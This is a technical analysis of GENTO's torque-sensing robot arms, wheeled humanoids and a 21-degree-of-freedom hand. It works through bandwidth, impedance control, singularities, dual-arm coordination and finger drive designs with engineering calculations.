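| 8 kHz | Corrections per second in the torque loop | M6S Lite | 0.125 ms | Gasgoo |
| 1 kHz | Control cycles per second for a customer's software | M6 | 1 ms | GENTO |
| 160 Hz | Torque-loop bandwidth | "Core arm platforms" | about 1 ms | GENTO |
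| 120 Hz | Torque-loop bandwidth | M20 | about 1.3 ms | GENTO |

An 8 kHz loop calculates a new correction 8,000 times a second, but the motor, gears and arm need longer to respond. Bandwidth describes how quickly the joint can follow a changing torque command. To measure it, engineers command a torque that rises and falls faster and faster, and note the frequency at which the joint's torque varies only about 71% as much as commanded. At 160 Hz, an 8 kHz loop makes 50 corrections per cycle.

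If the joint behaves like a simple lag, its response time is

t = 1 ÷ (2πf)

which gives 1.0 milliseconds at 160 Hz and 1.3 at 120 Hz. In that time the torque covers 63% of a sudden change, and it takes three times as long to cover 95%.

GENTO's bandwidth figures are good but not far ahead of its competitors'. Huayan Robotics (2026), which launched a seven-axis humanoid arm in April, claims a bandwidth of at least 100 Hz, or 1.6 milliseconds. It also claims 0.02 N·m at the joints, the same figure as GENTO. GENTO does not give the size of the torque swing in its bandwidth test, which can greatly affect the result, because a motor can follow a swing of 1 N·m at frequencies where it lacks the power to follow 20 N·m. The M20's lower bandwidth is reasonable for an arm that carries 20 kg, since bigger motors and gears have more inertia.

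Research arms commonly have a 1 kHz interface. Kinova lists that rate for a $45,000 arm with torque sensors in its actuators, and Unitree lists it for the Z1. The kind of command an interface accepts matters to a laboratory at least as much as its rate. Kinova's accepts position, velocity, torque and current for each joint, so researchers can write their own impedance controller. GENTO calls the M6's software kit open but does not specify which of these commands the kit accepts at 1 kHz.

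Gasgoo also reports that a two-armed Marvin had a latency as low as 5 ms and an average error of 1.89 mm in tests. Five milliseconds is too long to be the response time of a 160 Hz torque loop, so it probably includes other delays, such as the time between a computer's command and the arm's movement. Gasgoo does not explain what the error measures. If it is the distance between the hand and its intended path, the same error during contact would produce a force of 28 newtons at a stiffness of 15,000 N/m and 0.9 newtons at 500 N/m.

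### The first milliseconds of contact

Suppose a hand meets a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m while moving at 0.1 m/s. The force grows at

50,000 N/m × 0.1 m/s = 5,000 N/s

or 5 newtons every millisecond. A joint with a 160 Hz torque loop needs about that long to respond, so the force reaches roughly 5 newtons before the motors have much effect. With the M20's 120 Hz it reaches 6.6 newtons, and with 100 Hz it reaches 8.

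The arm's momentum then carries it further into the surface. If the moving parts act like a 3 kg mass at the hand and the motors do nothing, the force peaks at

F_max = v√(km) = 0.1 × √(50,000 × 3) ≈ 39 N

where k is the stiffness of the surface and m is the mass. The peak comes after about 12 milliseconds, which leaves a fast torque loop time to reduce it. On a steel block with a stiffness of 1,000,000 N/m, the force would peak at 173 newtons after only 2.7 milliseconds, and most of the blow would be over before the motors could respond fully.

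A low K does little to soften this first impact. The surface is 100 times as stiff as an arm set to 500 N/m, so the arm's mass and speed determine almost all of the peak force. Slowing the arm to 0.01 m/s cuts the peak from 39 newtons to 3.9. A lighter arm or a padded fingertip also helps. A low K matters more after the impact, when it determines how hard the hand keeps pressing.

### Delay, hard surfaces and flexible gears

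Delay makes a software spring behave differently from a real one. If the controller works with a position that is T seconds old, the spring force becomes

K(x_d − x_old) ≈ K(x_d − x) + KTv

The last term pushes the hand in the direction it is already moving. This adds energy to the motion and damping removes it, so D has to be larger than K × T or the arm will oscillate. With a delay of 1 ms, K × T is 15 N·s/m at the maximum stiffness and 0.5 N·s/m at a stiffness of 500 N/m. If the whole 5 ms latency were inside the loop, these figures would be 75 and 2.5 N·s/m. The controller also calculates damping from delayed readings, so raising D can compensate for only a limited amount of delay.

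These numbers make a maximum stiffness of 15,000 N/m plausible. A 3 kg mass on a spring that stiff oscillates about 11 times a second, and a 160 Hz torque loop is roughly 14 times faster. Stopping the mass without overshoot would take about 420 N·s/m of damping, well above the amount lost to the delay.

Direct force control can become unstable on hard surfaces. For example, a controller might move the hand 0.05 mm for every newton of error. On foam with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, each correction changes the force by a quarter of the error, so an error of 4 newtons shrinks to 3, then 2.25. On a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the same correction changes the force by two and a half times the error. A push that was 4 newtons too weak becomes 6 newtons too strong, then 9 too weak, until the hand is hammering on the surface. Smaller corrections would prevent this, but they would make the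 robot slow on foam. One advantage of impedance control is that it imitates an ideal spring and damper, which can't add energy to a collision in this way. A real controller can imitate them only within the limits of its delay and bandwidth.

Gears twist under load, so the motor's angle isn't enough to calculate exactly where the hand is. For example, a shoulder gear with a stiffness of 10,000 N·m per radian by itself acts like a spring of about 28,000 N/m at a hand 0.6 metres away. If the controller relied on the motor's angle and set K to 15,000 N/m, the hand's stiffness would be only about 9,700 N/m, because the two springs act in series. With a torque sensor, the controller can calculate the twist by dividing the measured torque by the gear's stiffness, and correct for it. The springy gear can also make the motor and the arm swing against each other, which limits how high engineers can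 set the torque loop's gain.

### What friction and model errors cost a soft arm

Low stiffness lets an arm yield to a socket, but it also lets friction in the arm's own gears hold the hand away from its target. Gear friction of 3 N·m at the shoulder is equivalent to a force of 5 newtons at a hand 0.6 metres away. At a stiffness of 500 N/m, the arm pushes with less than 5 newtons once the hand is within 10 mm of its target, so the hand can stop up to that far away. At 15,000 N/m, the distance falls to about 0.3 mm.

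The best argument for joint torque sensors in Tianji's arms is that they can make a soft arm reasonably precise. If torque feedback keeps each joint's torque error within the 0.3 N·m that GENTO states, the force error at the hand falls to half a newton. An arm set to a stiffness of 500 N/m then misses its target position by about 1 mm instead of 10 mm.

Gravity compensation is only as accurate as the model it uses. When a robot picks up a 500-gram bottle that isn't in the model, the bottle's weight of 4.9 newtons makes the hand sink by almost a centimetre at a stiffness of 500 N/m, compared with 0.3 mm at 15,000 N/m. The controller can weigh the bottle using the joint sensors and update its model, provided the hand isn't touching anything else.

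Another remedy works without a force sensor. *Fast Bilateral Teleoperation and Imitation Learning Using Sensorless Force Control* (2025) describes controllers that combine a simple model of each joint with a disturbance observer. The observer estimates whatever the model doesn't account for, and the controller compensates for it, so performance stays high despite some model error. But the estimate combines outside forces with model errors, so an unexpected half-newton could come from a person's finger or from a cable that weighs more than the model assumes.

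### Measuring gentleness

GENTO's slogan is "Touching the World Gently", but it advertises a maximum arm stiffness of 15,000 N/m. At that setting, an arm can hold a tool steady against a load, which is useful for driving screws. The figure doesn't measure how softly the arm can touch something, and an ordinary position-controlled robot may be even stiffer. The lowest stiffness at which the arm still follows its path accurately would be more informative.

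Other makers publish force figures in newtons, which readers can relate to an egg or a plug without knowing the arm's geometry. Tsinghua University's *7轴自适应机械臂*, the specification of a seven-axis arm with a rated payload of 4 kg, gives a force-control range of 1 to 150 newtons and a force-sensing accuracy of 0.1 newtons. Huayan Robotics also claims 0.1 newtons at the tip of its arm. Unitree's force-control accuracy of about 0.2 N·m and GENTO's 0.3 N·m are torques, which have to be divided by a distance to give a force. The 0.1-newton figures describe only what an arm can sense, and an arm with that accuracy may still make contact with a force of 40 newtons.

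A collision test would be more informative. The robot could lower its hand at 0.1 m/s onto a plate of known stiffness with a load cell underneath, then try to hold a force of one newton. The load cell would record the peak force, any bouncing, how long the hand took to settle and how much the force varied afterwards. A second test could measure how hard a person has to push to move the arm aside, both from rest and when it is already moving. Both tests would need repeating with the arm stretched out and folded, cold and warm, and with a hand attached, because each of these conditions changes the forces at the fingertips.

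## The arms and the robots built from them

Tianji builds its torque-sensing joints into three seven-jointed arms, and GENTO builds its humanoids around them.

| Arm | Weight | Payload | Reach | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6S Lite | 8 kg | 5 kg | 680 or 750 mm | Data collection and light work; fitted to Luna |
| M6 | – | – | – | Research and general handling; fitted to Marvin Pro |
| M20 | – | 20 kg | – | Heavy industrial handling |

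GENTO also writes the first name as M6-Lite, and 智东西 calls the heavy arm the M20S. GENTO's article on the exhibit gives no weight or reach for the M6 or the M20. Jack lists Marvin arms numbered 696, 809 and 920 as options for Skye. These numbers are probably reaches in millimetres, like Luna's 680 and 750.

### Payload and reach

The M6S Lite weighs 8 kg and carries 5 kg, a payload-to-weight ratio of 62.5%. 智东西 calls this the highest in the industry for force-controlled humanoid arms, but a rival had published better figures a year earlier. *Ultra-lightweight Humanoid Robotic Arm* (Realman_Robotics, 2025) lists arms of 7.2 and 7.8 kg, controller included, that also carry 5 kg, giving ratios of 69% and 64%. Tianji may still lead in the smaller group of arms with a torque sensor in every joint.

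A payload rating is hard to interpret without the distance and duration it applies to. Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* describes an arm that weighs 8 kg with its gripper and lifts up to 11 kg, or 138% of its own weight. Its continuous rating is 5 kg at an extension of half a metre, or 62.5% of its weight, the same ratio as Tianji's arm. If the M6S Lite can hold 5 kg at 680 mm, it is the stronger arm, because its shoulder then supports a load of 33 N·m, compared with 25 N·m for the Boston Dynamics arm. But Jack describes the 680 and 750 mm arms as lengthened versions, so the 8 kg weight given for the M6S Lite may be that of a shorter one. The hand's weight also counts toward the payload, so an arm rated at 5 kg can pick up 4 kg with a 1 kg hand.

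The M20's 20 kg puts a much larger load on the shoulder. Held 0.7 metres out, it produces a torque of

τ = 20 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 137 N·m

before the arm's own weight. That is well above the 87 N·m limit of the largest joints in the Franka Research 3. If the moving part of the arm weighs 15 kg and its centre of mass is 0.3 metres from the shoulder, it adds another 44 N·m. Accelerating the load upwards at 2 m/s² adds 28 more.

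The same load needs only 59 N·m of torque when held 0.3 metres out. The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current, and so roughly with the square of the torque. Holding 20 kg at 0.7 metres therefore produces more than five times as much heat as holding it at 0.3 metres. Because of this heat, an arm can briefly lift a weight that it can't hold for an hour.

A heavy load also makes accurate force control harder. GENTO gives its arms' torque accuracy as 0.3 N·m, which is only 0.2% of 137 N·m. It lists a lower torque-loop bandwidth for the M20 than for its other arms, and may also need to allow a larger torque error for it.

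智东西 reported in September that the M20S was the first force-controlled humanoid arm in the world to carry 20 kg. Within seven weeks, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot had unveiled a robot with comparable arms. According to 紫牛新闻's *既能拎40公斤重，又能拿捏0.5毫米精度* (2026), the G2 Max, unveiled on 26 October, has two seven-jointed, force-controlled arms that together carry 40 kg, and 50 kg at peak. It was already working on several production lines.

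### The free elbow

Placing a hand takes only six joints, so the seventh leaves the controller free to choose where to put the elbow.

Suppose the upper arm and forearm are each of length L, and the shoulder and wrist are a distance d apart. The elbow can then lie anywhere on a circle around the line from shoulder to wrist. The circle's radius is

h = √(L² − (d/2)²)

With L = 0.3 metres and d = 0.4 metres, h is 22 centimetres. The controller can choose the elbow position to avoid obstacles or to keep the other joints away from the ends of their travel.

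Software has to choose continuously where to put the elbow. Tan, Sung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Like Redundancy Resolution for Real-Time Bimanual Humanoid Teleoperation* that if a program considers only where the wrist should go, the elbow can drift or jump between two nearby targets. For teleoperation, their program copies the direction in which the operator's elbow points. As the operator's arm straightens, the elbow nears the line between shoulder and wrist, and a small tracking error can greatly change the measured direction, so the program gradually stops following it.

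They tested this on a two-armed JAKA K1 robot. In 15 still poses, the plane of the robot's arm differed from the operator's by 2.4° on average, compared with 24° for an established method that copies the whole body's geometry. The wrist stayed within about 3 mm of its target. During fast circles, the wrist error averaged 113 mm, more than twice that of a simpler program that tracked only the wrist.

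### Singularities

A singularity is a posture in which the hand can't move in some direction, however fast the joints turn. When the elbow is straight, for example, the hand can still swing up, down and sideways, but it can't move further from the shoulder.

Trouble begins before the arm is completely straight. For two links of length L, pulling the hand straight towards the shoulder or pushing it away at speed v requires an elbow speed of

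ω = v ÷ (L × sin(θ/2))

where θ is the angle by which the elbow is bent, with zero meaning straight. With L = 0.3 metres and the hand moving at a gentle 0.1 m/s, the elbow turns at 27° per second when it is bent by 90°. At 10° it has to turn at 219° per second, and at 2° at nearly 1,100. Tan and colleagues limited their robot's joints to 180° per second.

Singularities also affect torque sensing. The same geometry that stops the elbow from moving the hand outwards stops a push along the arm from turning the elbow. When someone pushes on the hand with 10 newtons, directly towards the shoulder, the elbow sensor registers

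τ = 10 × L × sin(θ/2)

That is 2.1 N·m with the elbow bent by 90° and 0.26 N·m at 10°, which is less than GENTO's stated accuracy. With the arm straight, the torque is zero. The force travels through the metal to the shoulder mount, and the joint sensors can't detect it. A robot that reaches forwards with a straight arm to press a doorbell can therefore barely measure how hard it is pressing, even with excellent torque sensors.

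One remedy is to keep the robot's elbow bent. If the software scales a person's movements so that a fully stretched human arm corresponds to 95% of the robot's reach, the robot's elbow is still bent by 36° at that point. The robot loses three centimetres of its 60-centimetre reach.

Another remedy is to let the hand move more slowly than commanded. Let σ be the hand speed that one unit of joint speed produces in the hand's weakest direction. An exact calculation multiplies the commanded hand speed by 1/σ to get the joint speed, and 1/σ grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Below a threshold σ₀, Tan and colleagues multiply by σ/σ₀² instead. If σ₀ is 0.1 and σ has fallen to 0.01, the multiplier is 1 instead of 100. The hand then barely moves in the weak direction, but the arm doesn't lurch. In their test at the edge of the robot's reach, the method cut the peak commanded joint speed by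 97.9%.

### What a crossed-axis wrist changes

GENTO says each arm has "an anthropomorphic cross-axis wrist that eliminates singularities". No wrist can eliminate all of an arm's singularities, because every arm has one at its furthest reach, where no joint can move the hand outwards.

The claim makes more sense for the wrist alone. Many industrial robots have a wrist that twists, bends and twists again. When it is straight, the two twisting axes line up, so two joints do the same job and no joint can turn the hand sideways. This singularity is awkward because people keep their wrists nearly straight for much of what they do.

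"Cross-axis" most likely means that the forearm twists and the wrist then bends about two axes that cross at right angles, one for nodding the hand and one for moving it from side to side. GENTO doesn't specify the order of the axes. In this arrangement, all three axes are perpendicular when the wrist is straight, so the hand can turn equally well in every direction. The axes lie in one plane only when the first bending joint reaches 90°, which lines up the second bending axis with the forearm.

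If β is the angle of the first bending joint, the fastest wrist joint has to turn 1/sin β times as fast as the hand in a conventional wrist and 1/cos β times as fast in a crossed one, for the worst direction of turning. For a hand turning at 30° per second, the joint speeds are:

| Wrist bend, β | Twist–bend–twist wrist | Crossed-axis wrist |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Impossible | 30°/s |
| 5° | 344°/s | 30°/s |
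| 45° | 42°/s | 42°/s |
| 80° | 30°/s | 173°/s |
| 90° | 30°/s | Impossible |

So the singularity moves from a straight wrist to one bent at a right angle. If the joint stops before 90°, the wrist never reaches the singularity, and "eliminates" is accurate for the wrist alone. Even then, movements near the end of the joint's range need high joint speeds. GENTO doesn't state that range.

The seventh joint reduces the advantage. When a conventional wrist is straight, swinging the elbow around its circle can usually supply the missing rotation, so a seven-jointed arm isn't necessarily stuck. But the swing needs room, and even a small turn of the hand may require a large one. The crossed wrist makes this swing unnecessary in the postures people use most, which supports GENTO's other claim, that the wrist makes teleoperation feel closer to natural arm movement. Tianji advertises such a design,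 and Stanford's *Novel intrinsically safe light-weight dexterous torque controlled robotic manipulator* also describes a "singularity free" wrist.

### Running two arms from one board

When two hands hold the same rigid object, neither arm can move freely. Ju, Wang and colleagues describe the arms and the object as a closed chain in *A Reactive Synchronized Motion Controller for Dual-Arm Cooperation with Closed-Chain Constraints*. Two seven-jointed arms have 14 joints, and keeping both hands fixed to the object imposes six constraints on their movement. That leaves eight degrees of freedom, six for moving and turning the object and one for each elbow.

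The arms can also push against each other without moving the object. Some of this force is useful. To carry a 5 kg box between two flat palms with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each hand has to press inwards with about 49 newtons to keep the box from falling, but pressing too hard crushes it.

Tianji controls both arms from a single board. Gasgoo calls this a "one-drive-two" architecture and says it synchronizes the arms to within milliseconds. The shared board probably lets one program read all 14 joints, calculate their torques and send commands in the same cycle. Separate controllers for each arm would have to exchange messages and synchronize their clocks.

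Two arms that share the same timing must still coordinate their movements. In *Tightly-Coupled Bimanual Control*, the Korean robot maker ROBOTIS describes software that treats the two grippers as if a rigid bar joined them. A programmer specifies where the object should go, and the software works out both arms' movements. ROBOTIS warns that even a tiny synchronization error can crush the object or send it flying.

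How bad an error is depends on the stiffness of the arms. Suppose they carry an object at 0.5 m/s and one runs a millisecond behind the other. The hands are then half a millimetre out of step. If each arm has a stiffness of 15,000 N/m, the two act as springs in series with a combined stiffness of 7,500 N/m, and the unwanted force on the object is

7,500 × 0.0005 ≈ 3.8 N

At a stiffness of 500 N/m per arm, it falls to about 0.1 newtons.

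Gasgoo reported a test with 5 ms latency and an average error of 1.89 mm but didn't specify the kind of error. EqualOcean's *Hillhouse, Meituan, and Tencent co-led the investment* calls it an average trajectory error, and the 5 ms a control latency. The 1.89 mm is therefore how far, on average, the arms strayed from a planned path while moving. EqualOcean also reports a repeatability of ±0.03 mm, but the two figures aren't comparable because repeatability measures how closely an arm returns to a point it has already visited.

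The two test results may have the same cause. A hand moving at 0.38 m/s, an ordinary speed for a robot arm, would trail its target by 1.89 mm if it followed its commands perfectly but 5 ms late. Neither outlet gives the speed, path, load or stiffness in the test, so this is a guess. For two arms holding one object, path errors of 1.89 mm matter more than a millisecond of timing error.

A complete system takes longer to respond than the arm controller alone. *RynnWorld-Teleop* (2026) describes a laboratory robot with two Tianji M6 arms and hands from another company, Wuji. The paper reports a delay of 18 to 30 ms in sending commands, which corresponds to a lag of 7 to 11 mm at 0.38 m/s. The robot's low-level interface runs at 500 Hz, half the rate GENTO advertises for the M6, but this may reflect the laboratory's choice of software rather than a limit of the arm.

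### Luna, Skye and Marvin Pro

Luna has two M6S Lite arms, a folding body and a base with four wheels, each of which drives and steers. The base can move in any direction and turn on the spot. Jack gives its top speed as 1.5 m/s, its load capacity as 100 kg and its battery life as four to six hours. It navigates with a laser scanner and ultrasonic sensors, building a map and tracking its own position on it.

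Fourteen of Luna's 26 degrees of freedom are in its arms. Jack doesn't say how the other 12 are divided. Rainbow Robotics' *Overview* describes a comparable Korean robot. Its larger version also has 26, with four in the wheels, six in the torso, 14 in the arms and two in the head. If GENTO also counts the wheels and their steering, eight of the 12 are in the base and four are left for the waist, legs and head. If it doesn't, all 12 are in the waist, legs and head, and Luna's body is much more flexible.

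Luna folds from 1.7 metres to 0.79, which makes it easier to store or carry in a van. The benefits reported by 智东西, entering standard lifts and passing through narrow doors, are less clear. People taller than 1.7 metres use lifts, and fitting through a narrow door depends on width, which neither article gives.

Folding also changes the robot's balance and the torque each joint has to supply. Jack says several joints in Luna's waist and legs have force control, so the body as well as the arms can yield in a collision. He also says sensor feedback makes the robot less sensitive to errors in its model of its own weight. Feedback could plausibly correct for joint friction, but to compensate for gravity the robot still has to account for how its body is folded.

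Luna's base stops within 20 mm and 1° of its target. With the hand 0.7 metres from the centre of the base, one degree adds up to 12 mm, so the hand can end up 32 mm from its intended position. This is about a thousand times the arm's repeatability of 0.03 mm. After driving to a table, Luna therefore has to look for the object again rather than just replay a recorded movement.

Skye has 23 degrees of freedom, and 智东西 reports a range of 785 to 1,695 mm for its lift. The lift suits laboratories and factories where benches and shelves are at different heights. GENTO designed Skye to run around the clock to collect data and for reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trying a task repeatedly. According to Jack, Skye records position, speed, torque and the force at the end of the arm.

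Marvin Pro has two M6 arms and an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small robot computer with 64 GB of memory, on a fixed base. Luna can have the same computer or the newer Jetson Thor T5000, which Jack says has up to 7.5 times the AI performance. Marvin Pro's fixed base removes the 32 mm of uncertainty that comes from driving, which makes experiments easier to repeat, but somebody has to bring the work to the robot.

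### Humanoids without legs

The robot industry uses the word "humanoid" loosely. Genesis AI, a French-American start-up, makes a robot called Eno with a wheeled base, two dexterous hands and no head. The Next Web's *Genesis AI thinks the humanoid hype is wrong* presents Eno as an alternative to humanoids, while Humanoid Guide's *Genesis AI unveils Eno, a headless humanoid with dexterous hands* calls it the company's first humanoid. Genesis AI describes Eno as "human in function, not in form".

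There are practical reasons to call Luna a humanoid. Even without legs, a robot with two arms at human height can use tools, shelves and worktops designed for people, and a policy can learn more easily from recordings of people when the robot's arms resemble theirs. There is also a commercial reason, because investors have put billions into humanoids, and a "mobile robot with two arms" sounds like older technology.

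On a flat floor, wheels use less energy than legs and need far less control. A walking robot has to keep its balance continuously and may fall if its power fails. A wheeled robot just stops. Rainbow Robotics' machine weighs 131 kg and is 60 cm wide. If its wheels are at the edges and its weight is centred, someone would have to push sideways at a height of 1.2 metres with

131 × 9.81 × 0.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 320 N

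to start tipping it over. A stable base also helps the arms, because a legged robot that presses on a wall has to shift its weight to avoid pushing itself backwards.

Stairs, however, stop a wheeled robot, and door sills, cables and thick carpets can cause trouble. A wheeled robot also needs clear floor for its whole base, whereas a person can step sideways over a box or put one foot forward to reach further. Jack's case for Luna depends on its use in laboratories, offices, shops and parts of factories, where the floors are already flat. Its suitability for homes is less certain, although 智东西 lists them among its intended settings.

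### Luna copies a visitor

Luna mirrored visitors' movements, then handed an object back to them. GENTO doesn't say what equipment tracked the visitors. *RynnWorld-Teleop* describes how a similar system works with Tianji's M6 arms.

The operator wears five trackers, on the chest, both wrists and both upper arms. A computer calculates each wrist's position relative to the chest, so the robot's arms don't move when the operator steps to one side. It repeats this calculation 100 to 120 times a second. A solver converts the wrist positions into joint angles, and another program smooths the movement by limiting each joint's speed, acceleration and how abruptly the acceleration changes. The arms receive the result 200 times a second. The operator also wears gloves that measure how the fingers bend, and the software converts those readings into angles for the robot's hand.

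People and robots differ in size, so the software also has to scale the movement. Tan and colleagues scale the line from the operator's shoulder to the wrist by the ratio of the robot's arm length to the operator's. If the operator's arm is 60 cm long and the robot's is 68 cm, moving a hand forwards by 30 cm moves the robot's hand by 34 cm.

In such a system, the person decides where the hands go and when. Software calculates the joint angles, positions the elbow within its limits, and blocks movements that are too fast or out of reach. The robot does not need to understand the task. At a lower level, the joint controllers determine how firmly the arm holds its position.

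GENTO doesn't make clear how the handover was controlled. The visitor may have guided Luna's hand towards themselves and opened its fingers by opening their own. A member of staff may have taken over, or the robot may have run a prepared movement. In the last case, torque sensors could help time the release. A 300-gram bottle held 0.6 metres from the shoulder adds 1.8 N·m to the shoulder's load. Much of that disappears when someone takes the bottle's weight, so a program can open the fingers when the load drops.

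A stiff robot with good position control can copy gestures in free air without force control, and visitors mostly notice the delay. Contact with the visitor during the handover is a better test of force control. If somebody tugs at the object with 10 newtons, an arm with a stiffness of 500 N/m gives way by 2 cm, while one at 15,000 N/m moves by less than a millimetre and feels rigid. GENTO gives no stiffness setting for the demonstration and doesn't mention any feedback that would let visitors feel what Luna touched.

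### Marvin Pro fetches an object

Visitors controlled much less of what Marvin Pro did. They described an object aloud, and the robot picked it out of a group and retrieved it. GENTO doesn't describe the software.

The software must first turn speech into words and match them to something in a camera image. Matching "the red cup" is easy if there is only one, but "something to open a bottle with" requires information about what objects are for. The software then needs the object's 3D position, a way to grip it, and a path for the arm that avoids other objects. After closing the hand, it should check that the hand is holding the object before lifting.

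A developer can build this as a chain of separate programs or train a single policy that turns words and images into movements. The Orin has enough memory for either approach. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, which leaves room for speech recognition on the same computer. GENTO doesn't say whether everything ran on the robot or some of it ran on a remote server.

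The visitor chose the object, and software decided everything else. The demonstration is therefore more autonomous than Luna's, but it mainly tests recognition and planning. Force control matters less, though it can keep the hand from pressing hard on the table if the camera misjudges the table's height. For objects that stand well apart on a table, accurate vision and a compliant gripper could be enough without torque sensors in the arm.

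Outside laboratories have used Marvin arms for harder tasks. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a two-armed Marvin that clears a table using a learned policy. The left arm puts chopsticks into a holder while the right one sweeps scraps from a bowl into a bin, places the bowl in a rack and throws away a napkin. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes every step within 120 seconds. GENTO gives no comparable rule for its stand and does not say how many objects are in the group. This makes a successful fetch hard to judge, since a random pick from three objects would be right a third of the time.

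The tasks in *PRISM* (2026) depend much more on contact. In one, a Marvin's left arm picks up a cable and passes it to the right arm, which lines up the connector with a socket and pushes it in. In another, the robot picks up a cordless screwdriver and tightens a screw. The researchers start each attempt with the objects in set places on a metal workbench, so the robot has less searching to do than Marvin Pro did in Austin. But inserting a connector is easier with an arm that yields on contact, so these tasks better match the abilities GENTO advertises.

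## The 21-degree-of-freedom hand

Makers build hands with many joints so that robots can handle tools and objects designed for people. A human hand has a little over 20 degrees of freedom, depending on how one counts, and 21 is a common total. Each of the four fingers has four, since the knuckle bends and swings sideways and the middle and end joints each bend. The thumb has five, with two at its base near the wrist, two at its knuckle and one near the tip.

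A robot hand can reach 21 degrees of freedom in other ways. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of more than 40 hands, lists one from the Shenzhen company Wuji with four motors in each of its five digits, for a total of 20. Adding a joint in the palm would make 21. BiDexHand, an academic design, has 21 joints, 16 of them with motors. GENTO gives only the total for its hand.

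### Joints that follow other joints

A driven joint has its own motor. A follower joint has none, and moves because a rod or cable ties it to another joint:

q_follower = c × q_driven

If c is one third, bending the middle joint of a finger by 60° bends the end joint by 20°. This limits the fingertip only slightly, because most people can't bend the last joint of a finger by itself either. The phone and car maker Xiaomi analysed 1,827 factory procedures before designing its own 21-DoF hand, and concluded that joints that nearly always move together can share a drive.

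Counting follower joints, which have no motor of their own, can double a hand's advertised degrees of freedom. *Open-TeleVision* (2024) describes a hand from Inspire Robots with 12 degrees of freedom and six motors. Two motors move the base of the thumb, each finger has one motor at the knuckle, and linkages bend the other six joints. Such a hand can close around a bottle, but it can't keep a finger's middle joint straight while bending the knuckle.

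GENTO does not specify how many of its hand's 21 joints have motors. The hand uses linkages, which designers often use to make one joint follow another. If the end joint of each digit follows another joint, 16 motors are enough. *DexLink Hand* (2026) describes a similar linkage-driven hand with 20 joints and 16 motors. But a rod can also connect a joint to its own motor, so GENTO's hand may have 21 motors.

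The prototype is probably not the hand fitted to Luna in Austin. GENTO writes that Luna has the brand's "in-house dexterous hands" and that the company is "also showcasing" the 21-DoF prototype, which suggests two different products, though it gives no joint count for Luna's hands. Luna's handovers to visitors are therefore weak evidence about the new hand.

### How many joints are enough

Hands on the market have between six and 42 degrees of freedom, according to 中国电子报 (2026), which interviewed makers at August's World Robot Conference. One maker, Zhou Chen, said a hand needs at least three fingers with three joints each, and at least 12 degrees of freedom in all, to hold an object while shifting and turning it in every direction. Zhou estimated that a hand really needs about 20 and called 42 redundant. Other makers warned that extra joints make a hand harder to control and more likely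 to break.

Xiaomi's study supports a similar number. Hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom had a 15–38% higher average rate of stable grasps than hands with six to 15, and the benefit shrank above 23. Xiaomi sells a hand with 21, and Pei cautions that the study comes from a vendor and isn't a controlled experiment. Pei also cites a review of 125 papers that found no benefit from a humanlike design for moving an object within the hand's grip. Twenty-one is a sensible number, but most expensive hands now come close to it, so it doesn't distinguish GENTO's hand.

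### Three ways to move a finger

Designers can pull a finger with tendons, put motors in its joints or push it with rigid rods. Each method has its own weakness.

Tendons are cables that run from motors in the forearm to the fingers. They keep the hand light and absorb knocks, but they stretch and rub. If a cable stretches by 1 mm on a pulley with a radius of 10 mm, the joint is off by almost 6°. Friction grows with every bend in the cable's path:

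T_out = T_in × e^(−μφ)

Here T_in and T_out are the tensions at the two ends, μ is the friction coefficient and φ is the total bend in radians. With μ = 0.1 and a total bend of 180°, 73% of the pull reaches the finger. Bending the wrist by another 90° reduces this to 62%. *MM-Hand* (2026), which describes a 21-DoF hand with its motors in a separate box, lists friction and changes in path length as drawbacks of long cables.

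Cable-driven hands also need upkeep. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that ORCA, an open-source tendon hand, needs manual re-tensioning after long use. Another tendon hand, Faive, failed to turn a cube in its fingers because its estimates of joint angles, based on cable length, were wrong during contact. Learned models are reducing this problem. According to Pei, a model that predicts tendon forces improved the fingertip tracking of one set of real robot fingers by 50%.

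Putting a motor in each joint avoids cables. Hand makers call this direct drive, although most of their motors drive the joint through a small gearbox. The software can command each joint separately, which suits training in simulation. The drawbacks are heat and weight. *Development of a 15-Degree-of-Freedom Bionic Hand with Cable-Driven Transmission and Distributed Actuation* (2025) adds that fingers with motors inside them are slower to start and stop.

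The product director of Xynova, a Hangzhou company, puts the power of a 20-DoF direct-drive hand at 150–180 watts in 宁佳彦's interview for 第一财经, *对话曦诺未来* (2026). The palm has a surface of 400–500 cm² and sheds less than 10 watts of heat by natural convection. According to the article, such hands often overheat and shut down after three to five minutes under load.

These numbers fit together. Warming one kilogram of aluminium by 40 °C takes about 36,000 joules. If a 1 kg hand takes in 150 watts and loses 10, it gets that hot in

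36,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 257 seconds

or a little over four minutes. The weak point is the assumption of 150 watts. A hand that averages 20 watts, because most of its motors are idle or lightly loaded, would take an hour, and by then it would be losing more heat to the air. Xynova also has an interest in the answer, since its own hand combines tendons with a few motors in the palm. Its article puts direct-drive hands at close to 1 kg, but Pei lists several with 20 to 22 degrees of freedom at 600 to 740 grams.

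GENTO uses linkages, which transmit force through rigid rods that turn on pivots. They are strong, stiff and cheap, and they drove the hands of most early humanoids. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* mentions a linkage hand that fits all its motors in the palm and still exerts tens of newtons at the fingertip. But every pivot has some play, and the rigid rods transmit impacts directly to the gears.

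GENTO says a single mechanical design addresses four long-standing problems: mechanical play, fragility, fingers that can't yield and weak grip. Solving any one of them is routine, but the usual fix for one makes another worse.

### Play and impact

Play, or backlash, is the distance a part can move before it pushes on the next one. Suppose each pivot in a finger has 0.02 mm of clearance. A rod with a pivot at both ends then has 0.04 mm of play, and if it acts on a lever 5 mm long, the joint can wobble by

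0.04 ÷ 5 = 0.008 radians

or about half a degree. In a finger whose three joints are 80, 45 and 25 mm from the tip, the wobbles add up to 1.2 mm at the fingertip. A steady grip hides most of this because it keeps the rods pressed to one side. The play shows when the force changes direction, as it does when a hand rolls a pen between its fingers.

GENTO uses a precise linkage with small clearances to limit the wobble. Cutting the clearances to 0.01 mm would halve it. But tight pivots cost more to make and can rub more, which makes the finger harder to push back. A knock that widens a pivot by 0.01 mm would also cancel the improvement.

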